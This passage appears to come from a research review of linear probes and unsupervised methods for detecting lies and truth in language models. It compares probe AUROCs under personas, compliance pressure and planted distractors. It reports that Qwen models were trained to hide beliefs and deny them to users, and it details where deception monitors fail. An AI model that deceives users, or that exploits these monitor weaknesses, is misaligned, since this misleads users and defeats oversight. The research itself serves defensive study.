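The likelihood test is a game of yes-or-no questions in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After 16 rounds, most of them with false answers, the model is given a new question, such as whether 11 is a prime number. It now assigns a higher probability to the false answer, "No", than to "Yes". A check confirmed that the false answer was more likely in every pair of true and false answers. In the original persona data, where each answer followed its own prompt, the true answer was more likely in 83 per cent of pairs.

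In the persona-belief test, the system prompt introduces a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. A probe that measures agreement with Nora instead of truth will rank 13 above 42.

The compliance test sets truth against a formatting rule, as in the square-bracket example in the opening section. In half of the worked examples, the prompt instead demands round brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "[13]" while the wrong one is "(11)". Scoring one type of bracket higher therefore doesn't help a probe unless it also takes the instruction into account.

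These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honesty instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honesty instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
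| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on plain statements has an AUROC of 0.070 for truth on the compliance test, which means that it scores a random false answer above a random true one about 93 times out of 100. Every false answer in this test obeys the formatting rule and every true one breaks it, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.930 as a detector of obedience. Its training statements involved no instructions, so they could not have taught it to score truth above obedience.

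The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scores 0.956 on compliance because its creators used the opposite of the intuitive orientation, which had worked better in their own experiments. On the original persona data, this orientation scores only 0.196. Reversing it would raise that score to 0.804 but lower the compliance score to 0.044. With the orientation that suits the persona data, the probe therefore ranks obedient answers higher, as the other probes do.

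The likelihood test may be too easy because, in the published example, each question comes with a line giving its correct answer, such as "Factual assessment: Yes". A probe could score 1.000 just by checking whether the reply matches that word, much as a probe could match Alice's opinion to the label in the film reviews. High scores on this test show that the probe doesn't simply follow likelihood, but they are weak evidence that it tracks truth.

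### How far compliance explains the failures

Von Klinski and colleagues argue that likelihood, persona belief and compliance explain at least part of why probes fail under the shared persona. The results on Llama support this only loosely. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score of any probe (0.032) but the highest score of the earlier probes under the shared persona (0.901). Zou's version of the honesty probe scores 0.069 on compliance and 0.824 under the shared persona. Whether a probe rates answers in the right brackets higher seems to be a poor predictor of whether it rates answers in character higher.

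Scores also varied widely between models. The DolusChat probe scored 0.989 on compliance with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. The chat version of the statement probe scored 0.791 on persona belief with Llama, 0.000 with Gemma 3 and 1.000 with Gemma 4. The training texts were essentially the same for each model. Which proxy a probe picks up must therefore depend on how the model represents the texts, and a probe that passes a reversed test on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

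Training data also doesn't fully explain the differences between probes' scores on a single model. The two probes trained on honesty instructions used almost identical texts, but under Llama's shared persona the first scored 0.438 and the second 0.824. They used different layers and different methods of finding the direction. On Gemma 3, the first scored higher, at 0.613 compared with 0.201.

### A probe trained on forced wrong answers

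The new probe uses simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of its training data is affirmative statements and a third is negated ones, as in the chat version of the older probe. The rest is questions paired with instructions that require the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive.

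This makes the true reply both disobedient and unlikely. Of the probability the models gave to the two possible replies, more than 99 per cent went to the obedient but false one. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these examples wrong, so training pushes it towards another feature. The probe reads the activation at the end-of-reply token, which is the same token in every example.

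The researchers also added the changes one at a time, which shows what each contributed on Llama:

| Version of the probe | Own prompt | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, read at their last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end of the reply instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced wrong answers added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

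Most of this probe's improvement over the original on personas came from reading a different token, before the researchers had added any reversed examples. The forced wrong answers worked as intended, and they account for the rest of that improvement and all of the success on compliance.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are also unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. In the probe's training data, these two proxies already point the opposite way from truth, and the tests repeat this in a different format. Persona belief is a fairer test because the training data contain no character with false beliefs, but three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000 on it.

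The best evidence for the new probe is its score under the shared persona, where the topics and wording are very different from its training data. It scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, and no other probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models both with and without the shared prompt. However, the shared persona again makes the true answer both unlikely and contrary to instructions, the two conditions the probe was built to handle.

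A probe can pass all three of these tests and still fail. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but 0.171 under the shared persona. The three proxies, as the researchers tested them, do not explain why it ranked true answers so low. The researchers accept that other confounds probably remain and that one might make their own probe fail.

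That probe is weakest on fictional roles. For the wizard under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3, compared with 1.000 and 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. A statement that is false in the real Britain may be true in the Britain of the novels, and the probe may partly register what is true in the novels.

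### Whether following a persona is a mistake

All these scores count a falsehood as a lie even when it suits the role the model is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues base this definition on what the assistant persona would say. They chose it for safety, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was faked is exposed to the same false claim whatever the model was doing.

Cooney and colleagues define lying differently: a model lies if it makes a false statement that it believes to be false in that context. They note that a model prompted to play a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs. In that case, the conspiracy theorist who calls the landing a fake is not lying. One could also say that the same character lies by calling the landing real, but that would not fit their definition, which requires the statement to be false.

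On this reading, a low score under the shared persona might be a success. The true answers are exactly those that contradict the role, so the AUROC scored against truth and the AUROC scored against the role add up to 1. The "Did you lie?" probe, which scores 0.171 on Gemma 4, therefore scores 0.829 at detecting answers the character would reject.

The probe's other scores don't fit this defence. If it measured sincerity relative to the current role, it wouldn't distinguish an honest assistant from a sincere conspiracy theorist, and would score about 0.5 when each answer followed its own prompt. It scored 1.000 on Gemma 4. It should also have classed 42 as a lie when Nora says it, since she rejects that answer, but it classed 42 as honest, which matches the arithmetic. The scores make more sense if the probe responds both to an unusual persona and to an answer that breaks character. Nora's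 prompt allows her to give either answer, so 42 doesn't break character. This explanation is a guess, but no single definition of lying accounts for all the scores.

Experiments can partly answer whether role-playing models sincerely hold false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model state a character's false belief, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended the belief 14 per cent of the time. After more thorough character training, it did so 62 per cent of the time and also relied on the belief in 70 per cent of related questions. A definition based on the assistant's beliefs therefore seems reasonable when a role comes only from light training, but harder to justify once training has changed which beliefs the model will defend.

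Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements in that study's probing tests appeared in the user's message, so the model may never have asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. This answers part of the objection, although the model still hadn't written the statements.

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute by testing statements that count as lies under either definition. They trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something that the models' written reasoning shows they believe. One version reasons that the user is female, uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, and then denies having any information about her gender. On these models, the "Did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Two earlier detectors that also didn't read the reasoning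 scored 0.52 and 0.50. All three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told versions without this training to lie. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there.

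## Measuring which of two features a probe learns

Reversed tests check a trained probe against one proxy at a time. They don't predict which feature a new probe will learn, and the mixed results with random words suggest that this is hard to guess. Two sets of experiments from 2026 gave probes more than one feature to learn and looked for a pattern in which one they learned. One set mostly trained probes without labels, using distractors unrelated to the correct answer. The other trained probes with labels, using pairs of features that always occurred together.

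### Features added to mathematics problems

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which also tested cluster normalisation, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues imagine a researcher who cannot label the task of interest but has unlabelled examples of it, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a language model trained only to predict text. An unsupervised method uses only the unlabelled examples. Easy-to-hard generalisation uses only the labelled easy examples, in the hope that a probe trained on them will also work on difficult ones. The easy examples were the "larger than" statements about numbers from *The Geometry of Truth*.

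Each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the methods had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not write out any reasoning. In separate experiments, the researchers chose one of the two solutions at random and added a feature to it:

| Feature | What the researchers changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
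| Sycophancy | The prompt reports that a professor gave the same answer as this solution | Over 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present | Within 2 points |

The methods included probes and ways of prompting the model, such as bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, the researcher puts those labels into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. The professor's opinion therefore harmed methods other than CCS too. The scores for unsupervised probes are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used labels to pick the layer where CCS did best on unmodified problems and to choose the orientation of each probe that maximised its AUROC.

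Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it is the most salient of the three features, but it is also the only relevant one. The prompt reads "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number. Someone who couldn't solve the problem would be sensible to trust the professor, and couldn't tell from a single prompt that this professor is right only half the time. Part of the drop may occur because the model treats the opinion as evidence, which it has no reason to do with exclamation marks. Testing an equally prominent but uninformative sentence, such as one in which the professor names a favourite number, would help separate the effects of salience and relevance.

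### When the prompt asks for the other label

Planted features are artificial, so Canavan and colleagues also used two datasets with more than one real label that a probe could learn. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. In one version of the prompt, the claim is that the statement is factually correct, and in the other, that it is politically left-wing. Everything else stays the same, so a method that responds to the prompt should switch from one label to the other.

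All the methods matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about political stance, and all except ensembles of principal-component probes still did so when it asked about correctness.

The second dataset, Civil Comments, consists of readers' comments on news sites, and the two features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. Even when the prompt asked about explicitness, the output of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. This is weaker evidence than the LIAR result, because a method that matches both sets of labels about equally well could be blending the two features.

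Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly return the most salient feature, whatever the prompt asks for. Another explanation for the LIAR results is that a statement's accuracy is harder to judge than its politics. A reader can often tell the politics from the wording, but judging accuracy may require knowing a particular budget figure or voting record. If an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know these facts, its activations contain little information about correctness for any method to find. The success of the principal-component ensembles suggests that the activations contain some such information, but doesn't show how much.

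*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests its unsupervised method on a deliberately impossible task, where the wanted concept has no connection to the model's idea of the task. In each pair of poems, only one contained the word "sun", and that one counted as better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. The method, which had done well on ordinary benchmarks, did no better than random guessing on Llama 70B. The model could surely detect the word, but nothing made it stand out as a measure of quality. LIAR is a less extreme case, because its prompt did name the wanted property.

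### Ensembles and labels from an easier task

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One combines CCS with easy labels by training a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and the supervised loss on the number comparisons. The hard questions should show which features are prominent in the task, and the easy labels should exclude those unrelated to truth. The other remedy keeps many probes, in case a less salient one tracks truth.

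The ensembles in *Three Concrete Challenges* combine 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences. Under consensus weighting, each new probe gets a weight of $+1$ if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and $-1$ otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but it uses no information about truth, so if most of them match the distractor more closely than the truth, the consensus probably will too.

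The alternative uses the easy labels to set the weights. If probe $i$ has an AUROC of $A_i$ on the number comparisons, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(A_i-0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j-0.5)/0.1}}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of one at chance. But in an ensemble of 256, a single such probe would have only about 18 per cent of the total weight if the other 255 were at chance. A probe for political stance should be near chance on number comparisons, so it gets a small weight, but it can still influence the ensemble if its scores vary a lot. Giving all the probes equal variance would limit this influence, but doing so made results worse.

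The remedies helped only sometimes. Ensembles of principal components avoided political stance on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Someone who had seen the LIAR result but had no labels for Civil Comments would have had good reason to use these ensembles there, and would not have noticed that they failed.

Another weakness of easy labels is that a probe trained on numbers has to transfer to a very different task. Canavan and colleagues tested such a probe on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version, where CCS reached 0.75 when half of its training examples were malicious. However, easy labels don't depend on the mix of safe and malicious examples. With training sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe, no other method exceeded 0.75 on either model.

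### Failures that nobody would notice

All of these scores need true labels for a test set, which aren't available for the tasks where people want unsupervised methods. The CCS loss can't replace them, since it can be as low for a probe that follows political stance as for one that follows truth. Retraining from different starting points may not reveal the problem either, because the same feature is salient each time and the probe may give the same answers. A researcher could check the method on a labelled benchmark such as GSM8K, but a good result there would only show that truth was salient in school mathematics.

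Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If people can't recognise the violations, they can't check the detector's results, and they may not notice that it has failed until it causes serious harm. The researchers recommend testing new methods on datasets with known distractors. These tests can rule out a method that tracks politics or a professor's opinion, but not one that tracks a feature nobody has thought to test.

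One of their own results shows a failure that can be detected only with labels. They mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and hoped that methods would give the opinions intermediate scores. Some unsupervised methods learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting treated the opinions as factual and classified all the liberal ones as correct. Someone looking only at the scores would have seen confident answers to both kinds of question.

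Labels don't reveal every distractor. The command sequences came from an earlier experiment in which a weaker model sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one of its own. *Three Concrete Challenges* reports that 58 per cent of the safe sequences contain at least one command from the weaker model, while none of the malicious ones do. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would score an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$, more than CCS achieved. The scores can't show whether any probe used this cue.

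### Spanish code against English prose

Canavan and colleagues infer that political stance is more salient than correctness because the methods followed stance, so they can identify the more salient feature only after running the methods. A second project in 2026 tried to measure salience in a way that predicts which feature will be learned. It examined what a classifier learns when two features fit its labels equally well, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

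The design uses all four combinations of two features. In the project's main example, they are language and the presence of computer code:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, class Y |

During training, every passage in class X is both Spanish and code, and every passage in class Y is both English and prose. A classifier could learn either distinction and make no training errors. The test passages are Spanish prose and English code, for which the two distinctions give opposite answers. A classifier that puts Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y has learned to detect the language, while one that does the reverse has learned to detect code. A language model fine-tuned on these training passages classified the test passages by language.

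The project repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, the planted word "walnut", sycophancy and false factual claims. The experimenters could build all four combinations for 663 of the 666 pairs of features. Training on both pairings (Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose) gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. Simple programs inserted marks such as the planted words.

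The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. One classifier was a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over all tokens in a passage. Another was the model itself, with all its weights fine-tuned to answer "X" or "Y". Comparing the two shows whether a result is specific to probes.

### One number for each feature

The classifier's log-odds measure the result of a contest. They are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the class that one of the features predicts. Log-odds of 0 mean that both classes are equally probable, 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 90 per cent, and 4.6 to 99 per cent. For features $A$ and $B$, the margin $D_{AB}$ is the log-odds of the class that $A$ predicts, averaged over the two test combinations.

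Two passages published with the results show how this works when emotional tone competes with lying. One describes the human skeleton accurately but in gushing language, and the classifier's log-odds for "emotional" were 10.4. The other explains in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Every sentence in it is false, and the log-odds for "not emotional" were 5.6. The average of the two is 8.0 in favour of tone.

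The project then gives each feature a strength $s$, chosen so that differences in strength match the margins as closely as possible:

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with one number per player and an expected result that depends on the difference. Suppose that language beats code by 6, code beats lying by 7 and language beats lying by 12. No three strengths fit these invented margins exactly, because $6+7$ is 13, not 12. The best fit by least squares gives language 6.0, code 0.3 and lying −6.3:

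| Contest | Measured margin | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Language against code | 6 | 5.7 |
| Code against lying | 7 | 6.7 |
| Language against lying | 12 | 12.3 |

Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would change nothing.

Such a rating could easily have failed, for example if language had beaten code and code had beaten lying, but lying had beaten language. To test it, the project left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest, and predicted the missing margin. For probes, the predictions explained 85 per cent of the variance in the margins ($R^2 = 0.85$) and picked the right winner in 96.5 per cent of pairs. For fine-tuning, the figures were 74 and 92.4 per cent.

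Simpler explanations were much worse at predicting the winners. Length predicted 53 per cent of them, and topic and paragraph layout predicted 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A classifier based on word counts reached about 67 per cent, partly because some features, such as Spanish or code, have their own vocabulary.

The ranking for probes hardly changed between models. On 100 pairs, the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B (1 would mean the same order). This is surprising because von Klinski and colleagues' probes picked up different proxies on Llama and Gemma. Features far apart in the ranking, such as Spanish and lying, probably keep their order across models more reliably than features close together, such as truth, obedience and agreement with a character.

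### Why the larger difference wins

For probes, a feature's strength depends mainly on how far it moves the averaged activations. A short derivation explains why. Code two features $A$ and $B$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that each adds its own vector to a baseline $\mathbf{m}$:

$$\bar\phi = \mathbf{m} + A\,\mathbf{a} + B\,\mathbf{b}$$

In the training data $A=B$, so the average of one class is $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ and that of the other is $\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$. A simple probe points from one average to the other, along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. On a test passage with $A=+1$ and $B=-1$, its score relative to the midpoint is

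$$(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) = |\mathbf{a}|^2 - |\mathbf{b}|^2$$

The probe follows whichever feature has the longer vector. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the score is $3^2 - 2^2 = 5$ in favour of $A$. The earlier example of truth and its XOR used the same subtraction.

The formula also predicts that reversing the pairing makes no difference to which feature the probe learns. If $A=-B$ in training, the probe points along $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$, and a test passage with both features on again scores $|\mathbf{a}|^2-|\mathbf{b}|^2$. The prediction held for nearly all the probes. Fine-tuned models were less predictable. One learned mood from passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

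The derivation is exact for a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearer class average, and approximate for the strongly regularised probes in the experiments. It also ignores noise. If activations vary more in some directions than in others, each vector's length has to be measured relative to the spread in its direction, so a shorter vector can affect the probe more than a longer, noisier one.

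This account fits fine-tuning less well. In fine-tuning, planted words and other fixed marks were much stronger than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. A single "walnut" hardly changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. The rank correlation between feature strengths in fine-tuning and activation differences was 0.63 when the project averaged activations over the passage and 0.85 when it used the activations at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

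### The weakness of lying and sycophancy

Leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters, and the choice between Spanish and English were among the strongest features. Both affect almost every word. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on data with a proxy would therefore learn the proxy instead of lying, for almost any proxy in the list. For probes, lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every layer, whereas language was strong in the first and last layers and much weaker in the middle.

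"Lying" here means that a passage contains at least one clearly false factual claim, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone, so the feature is close to what a truth probe is meant to detect. The project tested whether a feature loses only because the text expresses it weakly, as when one false claim gets lost in an average over many tokens. It did this by exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie. Across all the features, this moved the probes' margins by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. It moved the margins of fine-tuned models by about 3.7, enough to change the winner in 58 per cent of the closest contests.

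These rankings are for averaged activations, but many truth probes read a single token. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments, moving a probe to the end-of-reply token produced most of the improvement on personas. Lying may therefore be considerably stronger at a well-chosen token than in this ranking.

### Naming the wanted feature

If a probe keeps learning the wrong feature, the obvious response is to name the right one in the prompt. The project tried this with instructions such as to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. It compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

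Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 conditions, and usually did so even when the model had been favouring the other feature. Naming some of the strongest features moved the model away from them, perhaps because it already favoured them so strongly. On Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even for lying, which had been one of the harder cases.

The probes' outputs barely changed. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model encoded every later word, but the passage's activations stayed almost the same even though the model gave a different answer. A probe that averages over those activations therefore misses the change in the answer.

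Instructions might still have more effect at the answer token, where the evidence is mixed. Instructions to read questions literally helped unsupervised probes find truth in both Chinchilla and Mistral-7B. But Canavan and colleagues also took activations at the answer token, with a prompt that explicitly asked about factual correctness, and most of their probes still followed political stance. A prompt can make the wanted feature more prominent, but apparently not always enough for a probe to learn it.

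Changing the training examples has a larger effect. The project added passages from one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature. In the language example, this would mean adding English code to class X, so that only code fits all the labels. In nearly every contest, the added passages shifted the result towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 in log-odds, and the classifier got the remaining combination right in 69 per cent of cases. The classifier failed systematically when the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7, mostly with lying and other safety-related features. Von Klinski and colleagues had more success with forced wrong answers, which also break the link between truth and obedience, but their probe read the end of the reply.

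### How far to trust the ratings

An automated research system and an AI coding assistant did much of the project's work, using experiment ideas from people. Its author read the reports, looked at some of the passages and checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall account is right at around 80 per cent.

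The author's main concern is the passages. One language model wrote them and another checked them, so the four combinations may differ in ways neither model was asked to control. If Claude Haiku writes lies in a particular style, a probe might detect the style. But that would make lying look stronger than it is, so it can't easily explain the low rating. A more serious problem is that the author's tests used clean contests between two features. With six correlated features, probes and fine-tuning only partly agreed, and ordinary datasets usually contain more than two.

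The main model's small size matters more for fine-tuning than for probes. The probes' ranking was very similar on larger models, but in fine-tuning the safety-related features became stronger on Qwen3.6-27B, especially harmful advice, which strengthened the most.

### Why sycophancy ranks first in one study and near last in the other

Sycophancy did more harm than any other feature added to the mathematics problems, but it is among the weakest of the 37 features in the rated passages. The two studies use the word differently. In the mathematics problems, it means that a professor's answer matches one of the solutions, which bears directly on the claim the model has to judge. In the rated passages, it means that a reply agrees with a user's mistaken claim instead of correcting it.

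The probes also use different parts of the activations. Contrast-pair methods respond only to features that change how the model encodes the appended "True" or "False", as the professor's opinion does. Capital letters throughout a prompt would shift the activations of both copies by a similar amount, so subtracting one from the other would largely remove the shift. The same shift makes capital letters a strong feature for a probe that averages over a passage. The small effect of tense in the mathematics problems fits this explanation, since rewriting a solution in another tense changes many words but doesn't make the solution look more or less correct. A feature's strength therefore has to be measured in the activations that a particular probe uses, after any subtraction or averaging.

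Labels keep a supervised probe from learning a professor's stated opinion when the professor is right half the time, but they don't keep it from learning a feature that matches the label in every training passage.

A researcher who suspects a particular distractor could compare its strength with that of truth before training a detector. This requires passages with all four combinations of the two features, and therefore labels for truth. If people can't answer the questions of interest, they can't provide those labels, so the researcher would have to make the comparison on easier questions and assume that truth is equally salient in the hard ones.
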